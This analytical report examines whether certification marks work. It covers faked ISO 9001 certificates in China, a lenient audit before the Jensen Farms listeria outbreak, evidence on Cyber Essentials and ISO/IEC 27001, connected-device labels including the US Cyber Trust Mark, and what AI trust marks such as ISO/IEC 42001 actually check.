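China had close to 300,000 of the world's 1.5 million ISO 9001 certificates by the end of 2015. Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral (2019), in *Faking ISO 9001 in China*, interviewed 40 quality managers, consultants and auditors who worked there or with Chinese suppliers. They described four kinds of false certificate, which differ in how easily an outsider could expose them:

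| Certificate | How the firm gets it | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit | Someone alters a copy of a real certificate | Asking the certification body named on it |
| Unaccredited | The firm buys it from a body that no recognised accreditation body has checked | Looking up the body's accreditation |
| Paperwork only | An accredited body accepts a generic, copied manual | Visiting the factory |
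| Set up but unused | A consultant writes a full system, and staff invent records for each audit | Watching the work and talking to workers |

Interviewees thought that paperwork-only certificates were probably the most common kind. A firm has little reason to forge a certificate when an accredited body will sell it a real one. One interviewee had been offered a certificate for about €6,000. Around 70% said that auditors might renew a certificate without visiting the firm. Sometimes the same company wrote the firm's quality system and then audited it.

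These interviews can't show how common false certificates are. One interviewee guessed that 50% were fake and another 75%, but they defined "fake" differently. Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral found many of their interviewees through other interviewees, who may have shared a low opinion of the system. In a survey of nearly 7,000 company representatives for the UN's industrial development agency, 75% rated the credibility of certification bodies in China as good or very good. But China's accreditation body had promoted that survey, and certified firms have little reason to criticise their own certificates. Interviewees also described false certificates in Europe and North America.

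Buyers' behavior is more informative than the estimates. Several managers said they audited every supplier themselves, certified or not, so the certificate no longer worked as a signal for them.

### Jensen Farms

In 2011, melons from Jensen Farms in Colorado caused a listeria outbreak that made 147 people sick in 28 states and killed 33, according to CBS News' *33 Listeria Deaths Is Final Tally Tied To Jensen Farms*. Weeks earlier, an auditor had given the packing plant a score of 96% and a "superior" rating.

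According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012), the farm's big retail customers required an outside audit. One of them supplied a list of about ten acceptable auditors, and the farm chose Primus Labs, which subcontracted the job to Bio Food Safety.

The subcontractor's president, who had also worked for the farm as a consultant, had audited the plant in 2010, when it cooled its melons in chlorinated water, and given it 95%. The owners said that when they asked him how to improve, he called the cooler a potential "hotspot" for contamination and suggested replacing it. They bought second-hand equipment designed for potatoes and stopped using chlorine. He told the committee's staff that he didn't remember whether he had given advice.

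A different auditor inspected the plant for about four hours on 25 July 2011. He found three major faults: wooden surfaces on the packing tables, no hot water for washing hands, and doors left open to pests. He also wrote on the front page that the plant put no antimicrobial solution in the water used to wash the melons. He took no points off for this because Primus's auditors deducted points only for breaking regulations, and the FDA had only guidance on washing melons.

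After the outbreak began, FDA inspectors swabbed the plant and found listeria in 13 of 39 samples. FDA's *Environmental Assessment* (2011) describes water pooling on the floor beside the equipment, and washing and drying machines that were still dirty after the firm took them apart and cleaned them. The plant also put warm melons straight into cold storage, where condensation could help the bacteria grow. The July audit had given the floors 10 points out of 10 for being in good condition with no standing water, according to a USA Today report that the lawyer Bill Marler quotes in *Listeria Cantaloupe Outbreak*.

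The auditor could see the two things that the FDA considered probable causes of the contamination, the potato machinery and the untreated water, even if the floor was dry that day and swabs would have come back clean because the farm had installed the equipment only that month. He recorded the water accurately, so this was a different failure from the false readings in Gujarat. The checklist gave no weight to the untreated water, which mattered most, and nobody who received the report acted on it. The farm's distributor couldn't recall a buyer ever asking a grower to fix something after a passing grade.

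The conflict of interest may still explain why the checklist was so undemanding. Primus's president said it would be a "rogue element" if it held growers to higher standards than the industry's own. In 2010, 98.7% of its audits ended in a pass. According to *Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing* (2014), the suppliers who pay for food safety audits want the cheapest certification they can get, which gives auditors a reason to be less rigorous. The Association of Health Care Journalists (2009) cites press reports that some audits cost as little as $1,000, while the FDA spent $8,000 to inspect a plant.

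The Peanut Corporation of America was a similar case to Jensen Farms. According to Food in Canada, an auditor had rated the company "Superior" before its products made 691 people ill with salmonella and killed nine. These cases show that a high score can be worthless, but they don't show how often this happens, because audits that prevent outbreaks don't make the news.

### Whether reputation keeps certification bodies honest

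Certification bodies can argue that their name is their main asset, but the risk of losing it deters them from passing bad firms only if someone is likely to find out. Suppose a client is worth $15,000 to a certification body over three years, and a scandal would cost the body $500,000 in lost business. If passing a bad client has a one in 200 chance of causing a scandal, leniency costs the body $2,500 on average, while strictness costs it $15,000 if the client leaves. When strictness would lose the client, the body is better off being strict only if the chance of a scandal is above 3%.

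A management-system certificate rarely carries that much risk for the certification body, because most bad procedures never cause a visible disaster. Even when they do, customers have to connect the disaster to the certification body. Sites kept renewing TRUSTe's seal for years even though it did little to identify trustworthy sites.

Reputation does have some effect. Even in Gujarat, some evidence suggested that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. Interviewees in China trusted certificates from the leading international bodies more. One consultant said that an American certification body opened an office in China, which submitted some 700 certificates for approval within weeks. The American office recognised them as fakes, closed the Chinese office and reported it.

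But these effects were too weak to stop auditors in Gujarat from hiding most particulate violations. When buyers in China lost trust, many started ignoring ISO 9001 certificates altogether instead of switching to suppliers with stricter certifiers. Honest certifiers then lose along with the others, like the owners of good cars in Akerlof's used-car market.

### What accreditation bodies can detect

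Accreditation is supposed to solve this problem. An accreditation body can verify that a certification body's auditors are qualified, that it doesn't sell consulting to the firms it audits, and that its files show enough time on site. It usually also watches some audits in person. This should catch a certification body that renews certificates without visits, unless it also falsifies its files.

Checks of this kind are much less likely to catch an auditor who visits but is lenient. The files contain only what the auditor chose to write down, and an auditor will probably be more careful with an assessor present. At Jensen Farms, an assessor would have found a complete report by an auditor who had followed the rules.

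Accreditation bodies also can't act against certifiers that never apply to them. In China, interviewees described people who sold certificates and claimed accreditation from bodies they had set up themselves. A public register of valid certificates would let buyers spot these certificates and the counterfeits. The aerospace industry already had one, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) decided in late 2015 to build one for management systems generally.

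Certification bodies could in principle shop around for a lenient accreditation body, just as firms shop around for a certifier. The European Union limits this by having each member state appoint a single national accreditation body with public authority. The American system is more decentralised.

An accreditation body could find lenient auditors by making unannounced visits to a random sample of firms that had just passed, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat. For management systems, these visits would work best on facts that two people can agree about, such as whether the fire exits open, the gauges are calibrated and the water contains chlorine. The accreditation body could instead send certification bodies an applicant that ought to fail, much as American investigators won the Energy Star label for a petrol-powered alarm clock.

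## Cybersecurity labels: insurance claims and device marks

Insurers learn of cyber attacks when customers file claims, so they hold records that neither certified firms nor their assessors control. This makes cybersecurity a promising field for testing whether a label works. British ministers have used insurance figures to argue that the government's Cyber Essentials label makes organisations much safer.

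### How Cyber Essentials works

The British government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations from common attacks over the internet, including those by people with little expertise who use tools that anyone can download. Malliouris and Simpson (2019), in *The stock market impact of information security investments*, list its five groups of technical controls:

- Firewalls block connections from the internet that the organisation doesn't need.
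- Secure configuration means removing unused software and accounts and changing default passwords.
- User access control limits each person to the systems and data that the job requires.
- Malware protection detects or blocks malicious software.
- Patch management means installing security updates soon after they come out.

For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, an organisation answers questions about its own systems and an assessor reviews the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus has the same five controls, but an assessor also tests a sample of the systems. Both certificates last a year. The basic certificate costs £320 to £600 and Plus starts at about £2,000, according to Government Technology's *Ten years of Cyber Essentials*. Smaller firms get insurance against cyber attacks with their certificate at no extra cost.

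An assessor can check whether a laptop has the latest updates, so Cyber Essentials Plus should be harder to pass with paperwork alone than an ISO 9001 audit. The basic level relies on organisations to describe themselves, much as TRUSTe did. Even an honest firm can get its answers wrong, for example by overlooking an old computer in the stockroom.

The law doesn't require Cyber Essentials certification, but many customers do. The British science ministry, DSIT, commissioned a survey of current and former certificate holders for its *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024). Of these organisations, 35% said they first certified mainly because government contracts required it. A third of the contracts they had signed in the previous year required the certificate.

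About 31,000 organisations held a certificate at the end of February 2024, fewer than 1% of the more than five million eligible, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. Ministers often use a larger number, close to 190,000 by October 2024, but that is the total awarded since the scheme began and presumably includes renewals. The certified organisations are so few that they can easily differ from the rest in ways that have nothing to do with the certificate.

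### The claim of 92% fewer insurance claims

In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech marking the scheme's tenth anniversary in October 2024, cyber security minister Clark said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than uncertified ones. Clark presented this as proof that the scheme improves security. The speech did not include the insurer's name, the number of policies, the period covered, or any adjustment for differences between the two groups.

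DSIT cites an earlier, slightly more detailed version of the claim from the 2023 annual review of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cybersecurity. The review put the difference at 80%, using 2022 claims to compare certified organisations with others that had the same insurance policy but no certificate. This removes differences in what the insurance covers, but not other differences between the customers. The 92% probably comes from the same kind of comparison.

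Either figure may also rest on very few claims. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024), a review of 18 studies of security measures, cites a claims frequency of 0.12% among organisations in data from the insurer At-Bay. If British firms claimed as rarely, 10,000 uncertified firms would make 12 claims, and 10,000 certified firms making 92% fewer would make about one. If the certified firms made three claims instead, the reduction would be 75%.

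#### Firm size, sorting and free insurance

Large firms claim more often than small ones. Woods and Seymour reviewed a study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that revenue predicted claims better than anything else. Suppose that 0.2% of small firms and 2% of large firms claim each year, whether or not they have a certificate. If 90% of certified firms are small, their overall claim rate is 0.38%. If only half of uncertified firms are small, their rate is 1.1%. Certified firms then claim 65% less often, even though the certificate has no effect. Free insurance goes to smaller firms, so the two groups may well differ in firm size.

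Sorting could also lower the certified group's claim rate. Organisations in DSIT's survey thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place without certifying. If they are right, many of them would have made few claims anyway.

The free insurance might also lead certified firms to make fewer claims even if they had just as many attacks. A firm that sought out and paid for insurance probably had some reason to fear an attack, and remembers that it is insured. A firm that received a policy with its certificate may forget about it, or may not think a small loss is worth the paperwork. This would affect the comparison only if it includes the free policies, which is unclear for both figures.

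These effects don't each have to be large to produce a 92% gap in claims, because they multiply. Suppose certification halves a firm's attacks. If the firms that apply would, even without certification, have had only 40% as many attacks as other firms, and are only 40% as likely to report an attack to the insurer, the certified group makes 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.08, times as many claims as the other group. That is 92% fewer claims, although the certificate itself prevents only half of attacks.

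Some differences might bias the figure against the certificate. Government contractors hold data that attackers want, and firms often tighten their security after an attack, so certified firms could be at greater risk. These effects seem unlikely to outweigh those that favor it, but nobody can tell from the published figures.

#### Data that would settle it

Insurers already have most of the data researchers would need. They would have to release each policyholder's size, industry and past claims, how it got the policy, and the date and level of any certificate. Researchers could then use difference-in-differences on firms that were insured before they certified, with a baseline some months before the certificate to allow for the preparation effect. Firms whose only policy came with the certificate would have to be excluded, because no insurer recorded their attacks beforehand.

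If 1% of uncertified firms claim each year, researchers comparing one year of claims would need about 4,700 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rate half as high among certified firms. At the claim rate in the At-Bay data, they would need about 39,000 per group, which is more than the number of certified organisations in early 2024. Using several years of data would reduce the number of firms needed.

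The government could also run an experiment, since the basic certificate is cheap. It could pay for 10,000 randomly chosen small firms to certify, at a cost of about £3.2 million at the lowest price, and compare attacks on them with attacks on small firms that weren't chosen. Choosing the firms at random would remove the bias from sorting.

### What certified organisations report

The research firm Pye Tait carried out DSIT's evaluation, surveying 606 organisations with a current or lapsed certificate and 516 that had never had one, and interviewing 33 of the users. The results rest largely on users' own views, which were very favourable. For example, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, and 91% said the scheme had made them more confident of being protected if attacked.

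That confidence is weak evidence, because organisations that had never certified rated their understanding and confidence about as highly. DSIT suspects that both groups are overconfident. If so, a survey of opinion can't show which group is better protected.

Certified organisations were more worried about an attack, rating their concern at 5.8 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.7 for the others. DSIT takes this as a sign that the scheme makes people more aware of risk. The difference could equally arise because organisations that already worry about attacks have more reason to apply.

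The evaluation's best evidence of improvement comes from its interviews. Some users said that certification had revealed weaknesses, which the controls then helped them fix. This seems to conflict with the survey, in which users thought they would have adopted the controls anyway. Both could be true if organisations believed they already had the controls until an assessor's questions exposed gaps. In that case, managers would also be poor judges of how safe they would have been without the scheme.

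The certificate seems to work as a signal to other businesses. Among users, 61% said they were more likely to choose a certified supplier, and 48% said they saved time on checks when a supplier had the certificate. Among organisations that had never been certified, 23% preferred certified suppliers. These answers are self-reported, and DSIT didn't claim to have tracked purchases.

#### St. James's Place

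Large firms can also require their suppliers to certify. Clark told the anniversary audience that organisations which do this have fewer incidents among their suppliers. In DSIT's survey, only 8% of users said they had noticed fewer supplier incidents since they began using the scheme to manage suppliers' risks, while 57% said it was too hard to tell.

In 2023, the wealth management company St. James's Place began requiring Cyber Essentials Plus across its network of partner firms. Matthew Smith, a director there, told Government Technology that security incidents had since fallen by around 80%, and attributed the drop to the controls.

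This evidence is less affected by sorting than the insurance figures. The company required its partners to certify, so the change can't simply reflect careful firms choosing to apply. But partners that refused may have left the network, which would also have reduced its incidents. Smith gave no counts and no comparison group, so it isn't clear whether incidents also fell at similar firms outside the network. Companies often impose new rules after an unusually bad year, and the next year is then likely to be better anyway. St. James's Place may also have introduced other protections at about the same time. The figure appeared in a promotional feature about the scheme.

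The company could have tested the effect cheaply by requiring certification from a randomly chosen half of its partners in 2023 and from the rest a year later. Other firms that plan to require certification, including the banks that promised in 2024 to build it into their supplier checks, could still do this.

### Whether the controls prevent attacks

Researchers can test whether the certificate's controls work even if nobody knows what the certificate itself adds. DSIT cites a 2015 test by Such and colleagues in which the controls mitigated 99% of the weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet, compared with none without them.

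Woods and Seymour describe the method Such and colleagues used in the version published in 2019. Such and colleagues invented four companies with computer networks and drew 200 weaknesses at random from a list of 10,000 real ones. Of these, 137 could have affected the invented companies, and the controls fully or partly mitigated all but two of them (98.5%).

The test involved no real attackers, and Such and colleagues assumed that the companies installed updates promptly, which real companies often fail to do. Attackers also exploit only about 5% of known weaknesses, presumably the ones that give them the most access for the least effort. Woods and Seymour therefore expect the controls to stop well below 98.5% of real attacks. The test still shows that the controls address most kinds of weakness.

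#### Israeli firms and the 2017 guidance

*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, uses a compulsory government survey of Israeli firms with more than ten employees. In 2020 and 2021, 81% of the 2,500 recipients completed it. Firms reported which of 20 precautions they had taken and whether they had needed to handle a cyber attack in the previous 12 months.

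Gandal and colleagues paid special attention to six basic precautions: strong passwords, up-to-date systems, two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone), malware detection, software that its maker still supports, and encryption. All except encryption overlap with the controls in Cyber Essentials.

In a simple comparison, firms with all six precautions were about 10 percentage points more likely to have handled an attack than firms of similar size and type. This could be because firms add protection after an attack, or because the most likely targets protect themselves most. For the same reasons, comparing certified and uncertified firms could easily make an effective security label look useless.

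To get around this, Gandal and colleagues used guidance that Israel's National Cyber Directorate issued in 2017. Of the 993 firms that knew about the guidance, 384 said they had fully implemented it. The researchers used implementation as one would use a randomised offer, to estimate the precautions' effect. Firms that implemented the guidance were 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six precautions. The published estimates imply that they were about 5.8 points less likely to have handled an attack. If the precautions account for that whole difference, having all six lowers the chance of an attack by 5.8 / 15.4, or about 38 percentage points. For the firms most at risk, which were large and sold online, the estimated chance fell from 80% to 42%.

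The true effect could be much smaller. The 95% interval around the estimate runs from 81 points fewer to 5 points more, so chance alone might explain it (p = 0.09). The estimate also includes the effects of everything else that came with implementing the guidance, and firms with all six basic precautions had adopted more of the other 14 too. They had 18 of the 20 precautions on average, while the other firms had 13. When Gandal and colleagues counted all 20 precautions instead, they estimated that going from 13 to 18 lowered the chance from 81% to 58%, a drop of 23 points rather than 38.

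Firms also chose whether to follow the guidance, rather than being assigned to it at random. Gandal and colleagues treat following it as a sign of vigilance, and argue that vigilance prevents attacks only by leading firms to take precautions. That is doubtful, because a vigilant firm may also train its staff better or notice a suspicious email sooner, which would make the precautions look more effective than they are. Some firms probably followed the guidance because they had been attacked, which would make the precautions look less effective.

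The survey also counted attempted attacks that the firm had to deal with. Only about a tenth of the firms that handled an attack reported any harm from it. The study therefore supports the idea that basic precautions reduce the number of attacks a firm has to deal with, but it can't show how much money they save.

#### Which controls work best

Woods and Seymour ranked controls by how consistently they were associated with fewer incidents in the 18 studies, 11 of which came from industry. The best predictor was the organisation's attack surface, meaning everything an outsider could try to break into. Part of it depends on the firm's size, but a firm can reduce the rest by closing unused connections and removing software it doesn't need. In data from the insurance broker Marsh, firms that did this kind of work were 5.58 times less likely to make an insurance claim, compared with 2.92 times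 for the next best control.

How quickly organisations installed security updates came second. In data from the insurer Coalition, firms still using software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times more likely to make a claim.

Both findings support Cyber Essentials, whose controls include firewalls, secure configuration and updates. But Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation runs a control matters more than whether it has the control. Their clearest example is two-factor authentication, which cut an individual account's risk of being broken into by 99% at Microsoft. Yet it had the weakest link to insurance claims of Marsh's 11 controls, at a ratio of 1.44. One explanation is that organisations roll it out unevenly, and an attacker needs only one unprotected account.

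Woods and Seymour therefore doubt that policies requiring particular controls will reduce risk. Annual certificates have the same problem, because a firm can install every update in the week before its assessment and fall months behind afterwards, much as device makers' compliance slipped after they earned ISO 9000 certificates. The Israeli results are more encouraging for checklists, since firms gave only yes-or-no answers about their precautions and the answers still seemed to matter.

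The studies in the review mostly compare firms with and without a control, so sorting affects them too. In one, 69% of organisations with two-factor authentication paid the ransom after an attack that locked their files, against 81% of those without it. Two-factor authentication doesn't help recover locked files, so the difference more likely arose because better-run organisations had both two-factor authentication and a way to restore their data. Certified firms may have fewer insurance claims for similar reasons.

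### ISO/IEC 27001 and share prices

Larger companies often hold certification to ISO/IEC 27001, the international management-system standard for information security. ISO/IEC 42001 is the equivalent for AI. Malliouris and Simpson count 39,501 organisations worldwide with ISO/IEC 27001 certification in 2017. The version they studied had 114 controls, and its audits followed the same three-year cycle as those for ISO 9001.

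ISO/IEC 27001 is much longer than Cyber Essentials, but a certificate doesn't guarantee that a firm has basic security controls. DSIT's survey included 53 organisations with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate but no Cyber Essentials certificate, and 42% of them said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. That is only about 22 organisations, and their answers were self-reported, but it suggests that a buyer shouldn't assume a firm with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate meets all five.

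Some research on the standard measures share prices instead of security. If a certificate means fewer breaches or more customers, investors should pay more for a company's shares when they learn it has one. Researchers estimate how the share price would have moved given the rest of the stock market, and subtract this from the actual movement to get the "abnormal return". For example, shares in the outsourcing company Capita rose 0.787% on the day in December 2017 when a subsidiary renewed its Cyber Essentials certificate. The expected rise was 0.039%, so the abnormal return was 0.748%.

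Malliouris and Simpson measured abnormal stock returns around certification for large British companies with Cyber Essentials and for companies in many countries with ISO/IEC 27001. They added up these returns over six trading days, from three before the certificate to two after.

| | Cyber Essentials | ISO/IEC 27001 |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | 145 | 74 |
| Average abnormal return | +1.06% | −1.17% |
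| Median abnormal return | +0.20% | −0.92% |
| Share of certificates followed by a rise | 55% | 30% |

The study suggests that investors welcomed Cyber Essentials because it lets companies bid for certain government contracts, and many companies in the sample were in defence or staffing. ISO/IEC 27001 costs more to set up and maintain, and investors may have doubted that it was worth the expense.

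An average gain of 1.06% is hard to believe, though. It would add £20 million to a company worth about £1.9 billion, for a certificate that may cost a few thousand pounds. More than half of the certificates belonged to subsidiaries, and some were renewals, which investors had little reason to notice. A few large rises also pulled up the average, which fell to 0.30% when Malliouris and Simpson limited the influence of extreme cases.

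*The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* (Deane, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) examined 111 public announcements of ISO/IEC 27001 certification and found the opposite, a significant rise in share prices. Malliouris and Simpson report the average gain as 0.72% over two days, and suggest that investors in the United States, where these companies traded, may react differently from investors in smaller markets.

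The samples may also explain the difference. Malliouris and Simpson took their certificates from a register, which includes companies that certified without announcing it, while Deane and colleagues used only certificates that had been publicly announced. A company is more likely to announce a certificate when it expects a good reception, perhaps because a large customer has been asking for one.

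Neither study counted breaches. Share prices reflect how investors expect a certificate to affect profits, and a certificate could raise profits by winning contracts without stopping any attack. Gandal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Toftegaard that examined the technical security of Norwegian electricity grid operators and found mixed effects from ISO/IEC 27001 certification.

### Marks for connected devices

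Cyber Essentials and ISO/IEC 27001 cover organisations. Governments have also created marks for internet-connected home devices, such as cameras, door locks and baby monitors. Buyers of these devices face much the same problem as Akerlof's used-car buyers, because they can see a camera's picture quality but not whether a stranger could log in to it.

Singapore introduced a four-level label in 2020. At the lowest level, the manufacturer declares that the device meets basic requirements, such as having no shared default password. The next level adds a declaration about how the company designed the product. For the top two levels, an outside laboratory also examines the software, and for the highest it tries to break into the device. Wi-Fi routers must reach at least the lowest level to be sold in Singapore, so the label isn't voluntary for them.

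A label with several levels could avoid the problem Energy Star has with its single threshold, because a manufacturer can show that a very secure camera is better than an adequate one. Manufacturers may still design products to just meet each level, and shoppers may not know that the lower levels rely on the manufacturer's own claims.

#### The US Cyber Trust Mark

The American mark has taken longer. The Biden administration announced it in July 2023, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) created the programme in March 2024. The FCC's *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024) describes a voluntary label that combines the mark with a QR code linking to a public registry, which gives more detail about the product's security.

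To earn the mark, a manufacturer will have an accredited laboratory test the product and then apply to one of several private organisations called label administrators. One of them, the lead administrator, recommends the security standards and the tests. In December 2024, the FCC gave that job to UL Solutions, an American testing company.

The programme stopped in June 2025, when the FCC raised concerns about UL's joint venture with a Chinese company, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Seeking More Cyber Trust Mark Administrators*. UL withdrew in December 2025, after submitting its initial recommendations. In April 2026 the FCC replaced it with the ioXt Alliance, an American non-profit that certifies connected devices.

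In August 2026, the FCC conditionally approved two more label administrators. None of the conditionally approved administrators can yet authorise a label, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026). Each must first sign a trademark agreement, meet the programme's other conditions and obtain accreditation, which the FCC has not yet set up for the programme.

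The FCC took the programme up again on 27 October, when it asked for comments on how to run the label and put one of its commissioners, Olivia Trusty, in charge. Trusty aims to have labelled products on sale in 2027. The security requirements, tests and registry are still unsettled, according to *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. No product carries the mark yet, so it can't have improved any product's security.

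#### How long a security test stays true

While a refrigerator that passed its test last year will use about as much electricity this year, a camera that passed a security test can become unsafe overnight when somebody finds a flaw in its software. The owner's protection then depends on how quickly the manufacturer sends an update and how many years it keeps doing so. This fits Woods and Seymour's finding that update speed was among the best predictors of incidents at organisations. The American registry will show how long the manufacturer promises to support the product.

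The FCC is also deciding how often manufacturers must renew the certification. Its staff favour renewal every three years, while a committee of interested parties recommended every five years to reduce the burden on manufacturers, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). If renewal dates are spread evenly, the average certificate will be a year and a half old with three-year renewals and two and a half years old with five-year renewals. Staff may also propose more frequent checks on baby monitors, home security cameras and products for children. Comments are due by 23 December.

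Even three years is a long time in security, and most owners will have thrown the box away by then. Renewing the mark will mainly affect which devices shops can keep selling, unless manufacturers must also update devices that people already own. Shoppers may not realise this and could take the mark as a promise that the camera will stay safe.

#### Who will apply for the American mark

Under Spence's condition, the mark should separate careful manufacturers from careless ones if the tests are strict, because a careless manufacturer would have to redesign its products to pass. Early certified products will therefore probably be safer than average, whether or not the mark itself improves safety.

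Liability could strengthen this. The FCC declined to protect holders of the mark from lawsuits, so a company that displays it and then suffers a serious breach may have to defend its claim in court. That risk is greater for manufacturers with poor security, which are the ones that shouldn't have the mark. It may also deter careful manufacturers, since even they can't rule out a breach.

Manufacturers may be able to choose among administrators, as firms choose certification bodies, and would have the same reason to prefer a lenient one. Much will depend on checks after products go on sale, which the FCC has also asked about. Retesting models already in shops, as Energy Star's certification bodies do, would work here too, but the FCC would also have to repeat the test after each major update, because customers may then be running software that was never tested.

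This mark would be easier to evaluate than Cyber Essentials because researchers can already detect from outside a network when attackers have taken over devices on it. They would need to record how often this happens to each model before the FCC settles the requirements and manufacturers start preparing. Once labels appear, they could compare the change in labelled models with the change in similar unlabelled ones.

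## AI trust marks: what they check and how buyers react

People who buy AI systems have much the same difficulty as people who buy connected cameras, because a few minutes with a chatbot won't show how often it will be wrong or what it will do with their data. The marks available in late 2026 differ mainly in what the assessor examines. For the best-known one, ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor looks at how a company manages its AI but doesn't test any AI system. Other marks cover a single product, but the assessor may still look only at its paperwork.

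### How a firm earns ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and its partner for electrical standards, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. An article from the think tank CEPA calls it "AI's first global trust mark". ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, and firms get certified to it much as they do to ISO 9001.

A hypothetical company sells software that ranks job applicants and a chatbot for online shops. It first chooses the scope, meaning the products, teams and sites that its management system will cover. It could include the ranking software and leave out the chatbot. The certificate states the scope, but a logo on the company's website may not.

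The company then makes named people responsible for AI and assesses the risks. The standard also requires an impact assessment, which looks at the consequences for people outside the company, such as qualified applicants whom the ranking software wrongly rejects.

Next, the company chooses its controls, the measures it will use to reduce those risks. An annex to the standard lists 38, such as recording where training data came from, giving users information about the system and telling them about incidents. The company doesn't have to adopt them all, but it states in writing which ones it applies and why it left out each of the others.

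An auditor from a certification body reads these documents and looks for evidence that staff follow them. The auditor might ask for the latest test of whether the ranking software disadvantages women, then check who reviewed the results and what the company did about them, but doesn't repeat the test. Yearly checks follow, as they do for ISO 9001. The company may replace the model inside its software several times between visits, and the auditor can check afterwards whether it followed its own procedure for approving each change.

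ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates, came out in 2025, after the standard itself. Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, accredited its first certifier for the standard, the British Standards Institution (BSI), in January 2026. Any company that earned the certificate before then used a certifier that was accredited in another country or had no accreditation for this standard.

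A certificate doesn't directly show how often a model is wrong or how much harm it does. If the invented company's software wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants and a rival's rejects 12%, both companies can hold the certificate, as long as each has measured its error rate, judged it acceptable and kept the records. CEPA notes that the certificate doesn't guarantee accurate answers from ChatGPT or stop people from misusing Claude.

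The certificate might still reduce errors indirectly, since a company that has to look for bias may find some and fix it. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video software, told CEPA that standards had given the company structure for managing AI risks, data security and privacy. Standards could reasonably lead to improvement this way, but this is one company's opinion of its own work, and that kind of evidence proved unreliable for ISO 9001.

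### Which companies hold it

CEPA lists Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certificate holders. The certificates of AWS, Google and Microsoft cover only parts of their AI operations. Oracle, which helped develop the standard, has also announced a certificate, held by Oracle America, Inc.

A customer therefore has to find out whether the certificate covers the product it is buying, which can be hard. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) has a table of the company's business products and the audits that cover each one. On 28 July the table had columns for ISO/IEC 27001, its privacy extension ISO/IEC 27701, and SOC 2, a type of audit report on a company's security controls, but none for ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI may have earned that certificate since then, or may list it somewhere else. But a company choosing ChatGPT Enterprise could not have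 learned from that table whether an auditor had examined how OpenAI manages the product's risks.

### Marks for a single product

A mark for one product avoids the problem of scope, but it may not involve a test. Nemko, a Norwegian testing company, offers a mark for products that contain AI. Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark* lists seven criteria, which closely follow the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and a combined criterion for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

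Nemko's experts review the manufacturer's documents and procedures, which typically takes four to eight weeks for a low-risk product and 10 to 12 weeks for a high-risk one. The mark lasts two years, with a check after the first. Nemko presents it as independent verification that AI systems "meet the highest standards of safety, transparency, and ethical operation". But it says it doesn't test models for accuracy or bias, although it is exploring ways to do so. So under the accuracy criterion, the reviewers can confirm only that the manufacturer has a process for making its product accurate. A shopper who sees a mark on a product would probably assume that someone had tested the product.

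BSI, which also certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001, does test models for its AI Performance Mark. Its assessors examine the model and the data behind it, and confirm that the company has correctly reported its results, which can include how well the model sorts things into categories, how it copes with unfamiliar data and how biased it is. BSI's *iVolution is one of first globally to earn an AI Performance Mark* (2026) describes an early award to a Middle Eastern firm for LAIM, a generative AI product.

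An accurate report doesn't mean that a model performs well. If a model gets 70% of cases right and its maker reports 70%, the report is accurate, and BSI mentions no minimum score. BSI also makes the much stronger claim that the mark verifies that systems "are not influenced by AI bias", but it doesn't say how much bias it would accept. Its announcement includes none of LAIM's results.

A mark like this would need to come with the results to let buyers compare products, as the yellow EnergyGuide label does for refrigerators. Otherwise, the buyer knows only that BSI has checked some figures.

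An AI system that scores well in tests may not perform as well in use. In interviews summarised by the consultancy OwnYourAI, experts argued that a certificate for medical AI should cover how well the doctor and the system perform together. A system that spots 95% of tumours does little good if the doctor ignores it, and may do harm if the doctor stops looking for the other 5%.

The Digital Trust Label, from the Swiss Digital Initiative foundation, covers both procedures and some properties of the service itself. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) describes the label's 35 criteria, which cover security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. For example, the service must encrypt data in transit and must not use personal data to charge some customers more. Outside auditors check whether the service meets the criteria, and a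 committee of experts then reviews their report.

| Mark | What the assessor examines | Does the assessor check the AI's measured performance? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Procedures in the part of the company that it chooses | No |
| Nemko's AI Trust Mark | Documents and procedures behind one product | No |
| Digital Trust Label | 35 criteria for one digital service | Not its accuracy |
| BSI's AI Performance Mark | One model, its data and its reported results | Yes, but with no stated minimum |

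None of the four has a published pass mark for accuracy or harm comparable to Energy Star's limit on electricity use. Such a limit is hard to set for general-purpose systems. A refrigerator has one main job, and a laboratory can measure the electricity it uses to do it. A chatbot may write code and answer medical questions, and a low error rate on one task doesn't guarantee a low one on the other.

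### How the marks relate to the law

Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, makers of AI systems face the strictest duties when the use is high-risk, as with software that screens job applicants. According to CEPA, the EU has postponed some of the most demanding of these duties until 2027 and 2028. Until these duties take effect, a company that sells such software in Europe can use a voluntary certificate to reassure customers.

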